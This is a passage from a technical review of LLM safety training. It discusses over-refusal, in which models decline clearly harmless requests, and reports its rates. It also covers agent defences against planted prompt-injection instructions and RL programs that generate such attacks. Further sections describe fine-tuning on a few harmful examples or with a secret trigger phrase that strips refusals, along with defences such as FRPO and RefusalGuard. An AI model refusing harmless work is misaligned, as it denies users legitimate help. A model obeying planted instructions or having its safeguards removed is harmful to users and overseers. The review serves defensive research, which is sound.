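| RealSafe | 4.8 | 14.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvChain | 9.0 | 9.3 | 18.0 |

AdvChain beat STAR-1 on every measure, which means that much of STAR-1's over-refusal was avoidable. RealSafe resisted disguised requests better than AdvChain but refused far more safe prompts. The test of hijacked reasoning favours AdvChain, because AdvChain's training examples contain the same kind of misdirected reasoning.

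Zhu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can miss refusals worded differently. This matters because 169 of the 170 refusals by ASD-trained Qwen were indirect in Akhondzadeh and colleagues' XSTest results. Reasoning accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 49.3% on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and from 37.6% to 36.5% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the mixture of training examples while keeping the total at 1,000. More examples of resisting temptation lowered the attack success rate, and more examples of overcoming hesitation lowered over-refusal. They call this a trade-off, but with a fixed total, adding one kind of example means removing the other. Adding examples of overcoming hesitation while keeping all 800 examples of resisting temptation would show whether the two goals conflict.

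### Agents that must ignore instead of refuse

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, trained agents to resist planted instructions and measured the effect on the agents' ordinary work. They collected attacks with three programs that use RL to write planted instructions: RL-Hammer, PISmith and their own PIPETTE-Red. They then trained two open models on the successful attacks, with SFT and with RL separately. SFT taught the agent to take the actions that the base model had taken when no attack was present. RL let the agent act for itself and gave a reward of 1 if it finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. Both methods also used tasks without attacks.

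The test tasks came from AgentDojo, a different benchmark from the one used in training. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks and Llama-8B completed 40.2%. "Attacks" in the table is the highest success rate among three kinds of attack not used in training, measured on 40 tasks. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model and training attacks | RL: clean tasks | RL: attacks | SFT: clean tasks | SFT: attacks |
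|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 54.6 | 27.5 | 49.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 60.8 | 47.5 | 53.6 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red | 59.8 | 20.0 | 58.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama-8B, RL-Hammer | 29.9 | 25.0 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| Llama-8B, PISmith | 25.8 | 27.5 | 16.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama-8B, PIPETTE-Red | 35.1 | 10.0 | 29.9 | 5.0 |

In all six comparisons, RL preserved more of the agents' ordinary ability, but SFT made them more resistant to attacks. The first result is what one would expect if training on a model's own outputs causes less forgetting. With PISmith's attacks, RL left Qwen able to complete all but one of the 60 clean tasks it could complete before, but the strongest attack still succeeded 47.5% of the time, the highest rate in the table.

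Llama's attack success rates should be read with caution, because an agent needs competence to carry out an attacker's task, just as it does to carry out a user's. After SFT on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama completed only 15 of the 97 clean tasks, down from 39, so some attacks may have failed because it could no longer do much. A loss of competence can't explain the result for Qwen after SFT on PIPETTE-Red's attacks, where it completed 57 clean tasks and only 2.5% of attacks succeeded.

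He and colleagues attribute the loss under RL partly to its single reward for a long series of actions. An agent that ignores the planted instruction but stops too early gets 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker. Their own training method, PIPETTE-Blue, adds two things. First, the agent learns to check in writing whether new data contain an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's task. Second, each token receives a score,

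$$\log\frac{p_\theta(\text{token}\mid\text{told to ignore the planted instruction})}{p_\theta(\text{token}\mid\text{told to follow it})}$$

The model computes both probabilities for the text it wrote without either hint. If a token has a probability of 60% with the first hint and 10% with the second, its score is log 6, or about 1.8, and training reinforces it. A token that is equally probable with either hint scores zero. After adjusting for the average score, the method can therefore correct the step that served the attacker without penalising the useful work around it.

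After training with this method, Qwen3-4B completed 63 clean tasks, up from 60, and Llama-8B completed 40, up from 39. These gains are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of the earlier loss. Two larger models each completed one fewer clean task. For one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate of the strongest attack fell from 70% to 5%, but the share of user tasks the model completed during that attack also fell, from 97.5% to 90%.

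Defences outside the model can reduce task completion much more than training the model does. PromptGuard, a separate classifier, discards any incoming data that it flags as an attack. It reduced one attack's success rate against Qwen3-4B to 0.24%, but the agent then completed only 16% of its users' tasks, because PromptGuard also discarded the harmless data around the planted instruction. After training with PIPETTE, the agent completed 58% of tasks, with an attack success rate of 1.4%.

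Training included clean tasks from another agent benchmark, so success on AgentDojo's clean tasks is a form of OOD generalisation. He et al. didn't report how the training affected abilities outside agent work, so these results don't cover every kind of retention.

### Attacks that training did not include

These defences train a model to resist attacks, so resisting a new kind of attack requires OOD generalisation. The older defences generalised poorly. In tests by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, circuit breakers stopped every attack that searched for an added string of tokens, but requests rewritten by another language model succeeded 48% of the time, and prompts sampled from a separate text generator succeeded 92% of the time. LAT did no better against the sampled prompts. DAT, which trains on a wider range of harmful requests, reduced the sampled prompts' success rate to 15%, but rewritten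 requests still succeeded 38% of the time.

ASD's results can't be compared directly with these because its training included every kind of attack in the test, although with different harmful requests. The test with compliant openings is better evidence that its resistance generalises.

Training on more successful attacks doesn't necessarily make a model more resistant. PISmith broke 69% of the training tasks for Qwen3-4B and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. Yet training on PISmith's attacks produced the less resistant model in three of four comparisons. He et al. think this is because an attacker trained by RL finds one trick that works and repeats it in different words. A model trained on thousands of versions of that trick may learn to resist only that trick.

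PIPETTE-Red therefore rewards new tricks. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and the program reduces these descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies. It then scores how well the known strategies explain each new attack, from 0 to 1, and adds a reward of

$$r=\begin{cases}1-\text{explained}&\text{if the attack succeeds}\\0&\text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

PIPETTE-Red gives a successful attack a higher reward the less known strategies explain it, so an attack with an explanation score of 0.9 receives 0.1 and one with a score of 0.2 receives 0.8. By the end, the strategies it collected against Qwen3-4B scored about 0.6 on unseen attacks, compared with 0.2 for RL-Hammer's. Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the lowest attack success rates in all four settings.

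Variety is a plausible reason, but PIPETTE-Red also collected more attacks than the other two, and nobody has checked the language model's scores against human judgement. RL-Hammer did better than PISmith with a smaller collection, which is better evidence that quantity alone doesn't determine resistance.

The choice of test attacks matters as much as the choice of training attacks. Attacks prepared in advance succeeded less than 1% of the time on average against SecOPD, another trained defence for agents. When an attacker could observe Qwen3.6-27B trained with SecOPD and revise each attack up to about 250 times, the success rate rose to 30%. Under the same conditions, the success rate against PIPETTE rose from 0.5% to 5%. The attacker was a model with only four billion parameters, so a stronger one might succeed more often against both defences.

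LPA is an extreme test of transfer because every harmful request is new to the trained model. Merzouk and colleagues applied it to Mistral-7B, a model with little safety training, and the success rate of plain harmful requests fell from 79% to 33%. Attacks that searched for a string to add to the request succeeded only 3% of the time. An attacker could therefore do better by asking plainly, so the 3% figure badly understates the remaining risk. The search may have failed because the model stopped responding sensibly to odd strings, or because the search itself was too weak.

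### An audit of 21 models

Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models. The correlation between the two was −0.03, and they conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about its vulnerability. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, in per cent:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
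|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so frequent refusal is neither necessary nor sufficient for refusing the right requests.

A given model may still refuse more harmless requests as it becomes more resistant. Suppose each model could trade over-refusal against harmful compliance along its own curve, and some models had better curves than others. Models with better curves would score well on both measures, which raises the correlation, while the choice of a point on each curve lowers it. The two effects could cancel, leaving a correlation near zero despite the trade-off within each model. To find out what a model loses by becoming more resistant, researchers need to measure it before and after training, as Akhondzadeh and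 colleagues did with Qwen and Llama.

The correlation is also imprecise. With 21 models, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off across models remains possible. Hasan and Biswas found that their two automatic judges often disagreed about harmful compliance, and such measurement errors tend to pull a correlation towards zero. The harmful prompts also came from fixed benchmarks. Llama-3-8B answered 0.3% of them, but when Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the same model with attacks that could search for ways to disguise a request, the attacks succeeded on all 100 requests.

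### Staying close only on harmless prompts

Keeping a model close to its base everywhere would also preserve its weakness to attacks. An obvious solution is to make closeness depend on the input, so that the model stays near its base on harmless prompts and changes only under attack. Coalson and Hong train with the loss

$$\mathbb E_{\text{harmful}}\big[-\log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{harmless}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)\big]$$

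where $p_0$ is the base model, which comes first in the divergence. They found that $\lambda=1$ gave the best balance.

Coalson and Hong also interfere with the model's activations on harmful requests. Earlier research had found that refusal depends heavily on one activation direction, so an attack can disable refusal by suppressing that direction. Coalson and Hong find such a direction, remove it during training, and train the model to refuse without it. They then find the direction it now relies on, remove both, and repeat. This is meant to give the model several separate ways to refuse, so that suppressing one isn't enough. Across six attacks, the average success rate was 1.6%, and the models answered an average of 88.5% of harmless prompts.

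The second figure may be optimistic, because the harmless training data included 200 prompts from XSTest, which was also one of the two over-refusal tests. Even if the test used different XSTest prompts, the result doesn't show how the models would treat new kinds of harmless requests that look suspicious.

Evidence is clearer that a penalty on harmless prompts prevents the worst over-refusal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Llama with ASD for one iteration. It answered 75.6% of safe XSTest prompts with the penalty and none without it. With SFT on refusals instead of ASD, it answered 40.4% with a penalty and 1.2% without.

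But the penalty did not stop over-refusal from building up. Qwen's rate of answering safe prompts fell from 84.0% to 31.2% in five iterations, possibly because ASD measures distance from the model at the start of the current iteration, which already includes all the earlier changes. A relative fall of 18% per iteration is enough to produce that drop. A penalty based on distance from the original model would count the whole change.

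Averaging the divergence over prompts can also hide large changes on a few of them. Suppose the base model refuses 5% of the time on each of 100 harmless prompts. Training raises this to 95% on one prompt that mentions a weapon and changes nothing on the other 99. If we count only whether the model refuses, the divergence is 2.65 on that prompt but less than 0.03 averaged over all 100. Raising the refusal rate on every prompt from 5% to about 12% would give the same average. A penalty computed mostly on ordinary conversation can therefore stay small while the model starts refusing whole categories of unusual but harmless requests.

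Adding more harmless prompts that look suspicious to the divergence penalty should help. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did this for Llama, making such prompts half of the harmless data, but the final model still answered only 44% of safe XSTest prompts. Keeping the model close to the base model also preserves the base model's faults. Llama 2 already refused many harmless prompts, so Coalson and Hong replaced the divergence penalty with SFT on helpful answers.

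ASD moves the student away from the base model's response to a disguised request and towards its response to the plain one. The SFT used by He and colleagues similarly trains agents to match the base model's behaviour with the planted instruction removed. Both methods therefore train the model to respond to an attacked input as its base would respond to a cleaned version. This resembles the consistency term in RIFT, which compares predictions on an original and an altered review, except that the target comes from a frozen model. The approach works only if the base model behaves well on the clean input, and it can still reduce performance on clean tasks. SecOPD, which also learns from a teacher that sees the clean data, lowered Qwen3.6-27B's success on clean tasks from 93.8% to 84.5%.

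Making closeness depend on the input also requires the model to tell attacks from harmless requests, and sometimes the text doesn't contain that information. If a locksmith and a burglar send the same question with no other context, the model has the same probability of refusing both, so any training method that makes it refuse the burglar more often also makes it refuse the locksmith more often. This is a necessary conflict like the one in the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues.

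Most of the over-refusal in these experiments instead involves clearly harmless questions, such as how to stop a Python process, where refusing has no safety benefit.

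## Safety training that later fine-tuning undoes

A little further training can make a chat model answer harmful requests, so an attacker who can fine-tune the model doesn't need to disguise them. A developer can do the same damage by accident while fine-tuning it on maths or medicine. Both are examples of harmful fine-tuning, in which the model forgets the safety behaviour it learned earlier.

### Ten harmful examples, or none

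Qi, Zeng and colleagues described how fine-tuning can undo safety training in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). According to *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026), fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to raise the attack success rate above 90%, and the models kept their general abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as the Alpaca collection of general instructions and answers, also weakened refusals.

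Newer models have the same weakness. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on harmless data (maths problems, medical questions or general instructions). This raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from about 7% to between 33% and 40%.

Some of this loss is avoidable. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training choices cause it more often than any inherent trade-off does. In their tests, 16% of responses to adversarial prompts were unsafe after fine-tuning, and a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps lowered that share. Joshi and colleagues found much the same for other abilities. However, careful tuning does not stop someone who wants to remove a model's refusals.

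### The first few words

A common explanation is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Suppose a model opens with a refusal for 99% of harmful requests, but gives harmful help in 90% of the answers that open any other way. Only 0.9% of harmful requests then succeed. If fine-tuning teaches the model to start answering at once, and refusals fall to 40% of openings, 54% succeed, even though the model behaves the same way as before after each kind of opening.

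Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed this account in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), with a method called constrained SFT that protects the opening. It multiplies the ordinary SFT gradient for token $t$ by

$$\frac{2}{1+u_t^{\beta_t}}$$

where $u_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. If the probability has risen tenfold, the factor is 0.02 for $\beta_t=2$ and 0.89 for $\beta_t=0.1$. Large values of $\beta_t$ at the start of the answer therefore hold the opening in place, and small values later leave the rest free to change.

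Goel and colleagues tested constrained SFT on five models with three to eight billion parameters, training each on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes. Ordinary SFT brought the attack success rate to 96–97%, while constrained SFT held it to 4–14%. This supports the idea that the opening of a response matters a great deal.

In a second test, the training data taught the models to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a secret phrase. With the phrase present, harmful requests succeeded 90% to 95% of the time after ordinary SFT in four of the five models, and still succeeded 21% to 46% of the time after constrained SFT. Either safety depends on more than the opening of the response, or the constraint slowed the change without stopping it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues had also shown that training can make a model recover after a compliant opening, so shallow safety isn't inevitable.

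*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reports that three common kinds of safety training make only minimal changes to a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Asif and Amiri tracked the activation directions associated with refusal in Llama-3.1-8B over 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. On harmful prompts, the activations' alignment with those directions fell from 0.91 to 0.63, while the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%. The change was largest in the middle and later layers. This is compatible with the account about openings, since a model's activations determine its first words.

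### Training for the worst nearby model

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, try to make safety training itself more durable, so that whoever fine-tunes the model later needn't cooperate. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), considers every model $Q$ that someone might later make from the current model $\pi$, within an average KL distance $\rho$. It trains $\pi$ to maximise the reward of the worst one:

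$$\max_\pi\;\min_Q\;\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le\rho$$

The later model comes first in the divergence. FRPO also subtracts a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before safety training.

The inner minimum has a simple form. Take one prompt, and replace the limit on distance with a price $\lambda$ per unit, so that the worst $Q$ minimises $\mathbb E_Q[r]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)$. Define

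$$Z=\mathbb E_\pi\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big],\qquad Q^*(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

$Q^*$ is the current model with its low-reward answers made more likely. Writing out the divergence from $Q^*$ gives

$$\mathbb E_Q[r]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)=-\lambda\log Z+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $Q$. It is never negative, and it is zero when $Q=Q^*$. The minimum is therefore

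$$-\lambda\log\mathbb E_\pi\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

Sabbaghi and colleagues reach the same expression through a longer derivation that also covers other divergences. Finding the exact worst case for a given $\rho$ requires averaging the expression over prompts, subtracting $\lambda\rho$ and maximising the result over $\lambda$. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead fix $\lambda$ in advance. A very large $\lambda$ gives the ordinary average reward, as in GRPO, and a small one gives something close to the lowest reward.

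In an example with $\lambda=0.5$, two models have the same average reward of 0.9. One always earns 0.9, while the other earns 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise.

$$-0.5\log e^{-1.8}=0.90\qquad\qquad-0.5\log\big(0.9\,e^{-2}+0.1\big)=0.75$$

For the uneven model, $Q^*$ fails 45% of the time instead of 10%. Its average reward is 0.55, and its distance of 0.41 nats, weighted by 0.5, adds 0.20, for a total of 0.75. The steady model stays at 0.90 because it has no bad answers that later training could make more common.

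In practice, language models give every text some probability, so safety training can make harmful answers rarer but can't eliminate them. Making them rarer still helps, because fine-tuning must then change the model more to bring them back. For a model to comply 90% of the time after fine-tuning, its KL divergence from the original model must be at least 1.8 nats if the original complied one time in ten, and at least 12 nats if it complied one time in a million.

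FRPO also corrects bad answers differently from GRPO. Suppose the model writes four answers to a prompt and $\lambda$ is 0.2. A positive weight makes an answer more likely:

| Reward | Weight in GRPO | Weight in FRPO |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | +0.38 | +0.20 |
| 1 | +0.38 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.13 | +0.14 |
| 0 | −0.63 | −0.53 |

GRPO discourages the mediocre answer because it is below average. FRPO encourages it and directs all the discouragement at the worst one.

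### What survived the second round of training

Sabbaghi and colleagues gave Mistral-v0.1-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct safety training on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either GRPO or FRPO. After later fine-tuning on Alpaca or GSM8K, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models, with a wider gap for Mistral. The FRPO models still became less safe during fine-tuning, but more slowly. Across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate and other settings, FRPO-trained Mistral stayed safer than the GRPO version.

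The clearest numbers come from a test without any safety content. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition maths, then fine-tuned it on code with LoRA. MATH500 is a maths test, MBPP+ is a programming test, and all scores are percentages:

| Maths training | MATH500 before code | MATH500 after code | MBPP+ after code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| FRPO, $\lambda$ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
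| FRPO, $\lambda$ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| FRPO, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

With $\lambda=2$, FRPO kept 22 points more of its maths performance than GRPO and learned programming equally well. The best $\lambda$ here was ten times the best value for safety training, 0.2. This fits the paper's approximate rule that $\lambda$ should equal the standard deviation of the reward divided by $\sqrt{2\rho}$, because the maths rewards varied about ten times as much as the safety rewards.

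The rule is less well founded than the match suggests. In the theory, $\rho$ is a distance over whole answers, but Sabbaghi and colleagues substitute the distance per token, which was 0.02 to 0.3 nats in their fine-tuning runs. At 0.1 nats per token, the distance over a 120-token answer is 12 nats. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore go far beyond the neighbourhood that the theory covers at their chosen $\lambda$, so the case for FRPO rests on the experiments.

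Those experiments used only ordinary data for the later fine-tuning. They show that FRPO gives some protection against accidental loss of safety training, but they did not test whether it would withstand fine-tuning on Qi and colleagues' ten harmful examples.

Three smaller results bear on how the protection works:

- Penalising distance from the original model less during safety training, within limits that kept the model helpful, made safety more durable. A model may have to move further from its starting point to find behaviour that later training won't easily undo.
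- A method that looks for weights whose small changes do little harm, called sharpness-aware minimisation, also preserved more safety than plain GRPO, but less than FRPO.
- Mixing new answers to 5% of the safety prompts into the GSM8K data helped further, and FRPO combined with this mixture did best.

### Protection during the later fine-tuning

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can build protection into the training it runs for customers. Nam and colleagues tried this with their general-purpose regulariser, described in the next section. Adaptive regularisation and RefusalGuard are designed specifically for safety.

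Adaptive regularisation, the method of Goel and colleagues, keeps a model close to its base only when the training data look dangerous. Its loss is

$$(1-\beta)\,\ell_{\text{SFT}}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0),\qquad\beta=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s$$

where $p_0$ is the base model and $s$ is a risk score from 0 to 1. With limits of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, a harmless batch puts 90% of the weight on learning the task, and the most dangerous kind puts 90% on staying close. The score comes either from another language model acting as judge or from a simple classifier that reads the base model's activations. The classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 90% of the time.

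These are the attack success rates, in per cent, after training on the 300 harmful examples:

| Model | Before | SFT | Constrained SFT | Adaptive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4 | 97.3 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 96.9 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0 | 96.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 96.9 | 13.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7 | 96.9 | 14.0 | 9.1 |

Adaptive regularisation also did better against the secret phrase, with attack success rates of 4% to 18%. When 100 examples taught the models to call themselves absolutely obedient, it beat constrained SFT on four of the five models. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate still rose from 3.4% to 16.0%, perhaps because a detector that scores examples as they arrive flags little in the obedience examples as harmful.

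Goel and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and usefulness is "not fundamental" and comes from penalties that don't adapt. Their tests on harmful data can't establish this. Nearly every example in that data is dangerous, so a fixed, strong penalty should work about as well, and there is no useful task on which to measure a drop in performance. On the useful tasks, Alpaca and GSM8K, they describe performance as "competitive", which could still mean somewhat worse.

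RefusalGuard limits the direction of change instead of its size. It freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to the activations. Before training, Asif and Amiri identify the directions that the base model uses for refusal. During training, they penalise the squared length of each edit's component along those directions. If refusal used only the first of two coordinates, an edit of (0.3, 0.8) would incur a penalty of 0.09 for the 0.3 and nothing for the 0.8.

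After harmless fine-tuning, the results in per cent were as follows. The attack columns give the range over three benchmarks.

| Model and task | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard | Attacks, LoRA | Attacks, RefusalGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 81.0 | 79.3 | 34–39 | 3.5–5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 79.2 | 77.5 | 33–38 | 4.0–5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 82.7 | 80.4 | 35–40 | 4.8–5.5 |
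| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 78.0 | 74.3 | 39–46 | 5.0–7.0 |

The protection lowered task accuracy by about two to four points. The loss looks larger after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. In that test, RefusalGuard cut the attack success rate from around 70% to 3% or less, but scored 6 to 10 points below LoRA on general benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The benchmark comparison leaves out the base model, so it doesn't show whether RefusalGuard lowered the scores or LoRA raised them.

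Varying the strength of the penalty gives a cleaner view, because nothing else about the method changes. For Llama-3.1-8B:

| Penalty strength | Attack success (%) | Usefulness score (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 41 | 78.1 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 77.6 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 77.2 |
| 0.20 | 9 | 76.4 |
| 0.50 | 7 | 74.9 |

The first increase of 0.10 lowers attack success by 29 points and usefulness by less than one point. Going from 0.20 to 0.50 lowers attack success by only two more points and usefulness by 1.5. Most of the safety loss could therefore be prevented with little loss of usefulness, though a trade-off appears at the higher values.

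The attack figures are hard to reconcile. Even with the strongest penalty in this table, 7% of attacks succeeded, yet in the main tests the rate for the same model was 3.5% to 5.5% after harmless training and 2% or less after harmful training. Training on ten harmful examples should not leave a model safer than training on maths problems. Different prompts or settings may explain these discrepancies, but differences of a few points deserve little trust. Asif and Amiri also didn't test for over-refusal, which was the main drawback of the safety training described in the previous section.

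*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tested SafeLoRA, a version of LoRA meant to preserve safety. On Llama models, SafeLoRA improved safety but lowered task accuracy on all four datasets. On an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, both safety and accuracy got worse.

### Limits from theory

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse two fine-tuning strategies that take safety into account. In their analysis, the achievable balance between safety and capability depends on how similar the data are, how much the contexts overlap and the shape of the safety loss around the aligned model. They check these results with numerical experiments.

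A small calculation shows why overlap should matter. Suppose the safety data call for refusing a certain prompt and the task data call for answering it. If the model refuses with probability $q$, its losses on that prompt are

$$L_{\text{safety}}=-\log q,\qquad L_{\text{task}}=-\log(1-q)$$

Refusing 95% of the time gives a safety loss of 0.05 and a task loss of 3.0, and no training method can lower one without raising the other. But if 2% of the task prompts overlap in this way, they add just 0.06 to the average task loss. With no overlap, a flexible enough model could bring both losses to zero.

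The curvature of the safety loss affects how far a model's weights can move before safety degrades. If moving the weights by a distance $d$ raises the safety loss by $\tfrac12 c\,d^2$, where $c$ measures curvature, a model with a tenth of the curvature can move about 3.2 times as far for the same increase in that loss. FRPO trains for a similar kind of flatness, but in the model's outputs instead of its weights.

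Kwak and colleagues dispute the theory's premise that fine-tuning for capability inevitably compromises safety. Both positions can be partly right, since a limit may exist while careless training falls far short of it. The theory's limits also apply to only two particular strategies, whereas the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier on the data distribution it considers.

### Does resisting harmful change block useful change?

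Making safety training harder to undo can also make a model harder to fine-tune for legitimate uses. TAR, a method from 2024, simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training. When Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR-trained Llama-3 on Alpaca, its loss jumped at the start and it fitted the new data less well than other models did. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, its helpfulness score fell to about 0.1. Its answers to harmful requests also became less harmful, but only because the model could no longer help much with anything.

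FRPO, by contrast, still allowed useful change. Fine-tuning on GSM8K raised the FRPO-trained Mistral's score on those problems from 48.7% to 56.2%, and the GRPO-trained model's from 48.4% to 55.5%. But FRPO protected only the behaviour its reward measured. The same fine-tuning lowered the FRPO model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 31.1% to 24.4%, and the GRPO model also ended at 24.4%.

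Safety and helpfulness conflicted when the later training rewarded long, detailed answers. After Sabbaghi and colleagues used RL on UltraFeedback, a set of complex requests, every model also gave more detailed answers to harmful prompts. The models trained with smaller values of $\lambda$ stayed safer but improved slightly less in helpfulness, and together with GRPO they formed a Pareto frontier.

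Maths and coding tasks rarely involve requests that a safe model would refuse, so a defence can allow fine-tuning on them. But a hospital that wants its model to discuss lethal doses with toxicologists needs a change that a risk detector or a penalty on refusal directions would treat the same as an attack. The hospital would have to switch the protection off for those questions.

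## One training objective for several goals

The usual way to train for several goals at once is to multiply each goal's loss by a weight and add the results:

$$L(\theta)=w_1L_1(\theta)+w_2L_2(\theta)+\dots$$

RIFT combines its task, consistency and retention terms this way, and most of the defences for chat models do something similar. Other methods change the gradients before combining them, or add one penalty that should help with several goals.

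### Compromises that no weights can reach

The developer has to choose how much weight to give each goal, and weights that suit one task may not suit another. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, varied the balance between a safety loss and a task loss while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on four kinds of task. A fairly wide range of weights improved performance on code without making the model much less safe, but the range for maths was narrow, and for some pairs of tasks the ranges barely overlapped. A company that fine-tunes models for many customers therefore can't rely on the same weights for all of them.

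Fixed loss weights also protect less as training goes on. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 harmful examples, using four defences that add a safety loss to the task loss. Even with the best defence, the attack success rate rose from 4.6% after five passes through the data to 26.4% after twenty.

Weighted sums also have a mathematical limitation. Suppose that training could produce three models with the losses below, and that the two goals have weights $w$ and $1-w$.

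| Model | Loss on goal 1 | Loss on goal 2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 1 | $1-w$ |
| B | 1 | 0 | $w$ |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

No model here dominates another, so C is on the Pareto frontier and may be the model the developer wants. But either $w$ or $1-w$ is always 0.5 or less, so A or B always has a lower weighted sum than C. If C's losses were both 0.4, any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) gives the general rule that minimising a weighted sum finds only models on the convex part of the frontier.

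A straight frontier also causes problems for a weighted objective. In an example from *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026), equal weights give every model on the frontier the same score, while any other weights select one of the two ends. A developer who adjusted the weights gradually would see the result jump from one end to the other.

One alternative is to minimise the worst weighted shortfall instead of the sum. *Divide and Learn* (2026) gives this as

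$$\max_i\;w_i\,\lvert L_i(\theta)-z_i\rvert$$

where $z_i$ is the target for goal $i$. With targets of zero and equal weights, A and B both score 0.5 and C scores 0.3, so C wins. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) uses a smoothed version of this formula to balance several rewards in a language model.

Another option is to optimise one goal and set limits on the rest, as *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) does. If the developer minimises the loss on goal 1 and allows a loss of at most 0.7 on goal 2, the limit rules out A, and C is better than B because its loss on goal 1 is lower.

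It is unclear how often fine-tuning has a frontier shaped like the one in the table. A system that used A for a random half of its inputs and B for the rest would average 0.5 on both goals, which is better than C. For losses that are negative log-probabilities, a single network that averaged the predictions of A and B would do at least as well as that system. C can therefore be on the frontier only if the network is too small to represent that average or training can't find it. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) similarly frames the question as whether each model on the frontier can be reached with some weighting of the losses, in which case specialised methods have no inherent advantage.

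The limitation also doesn't matter if the goals hardly conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for better harnesses, the software that surrounds an AI agent. On one benchmark, the early rounds produced two harnesses, each better on a different goal, but by the last round a single harness was best on both goals.

### Gradients that pull in opposite directions

The losses in a weighted sum can also conflict during training. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and training takes small steps in the opposite direction. Two gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees (that is, if its cosine is negative), because a small step against one gradient then lowers that loss but raises the other.

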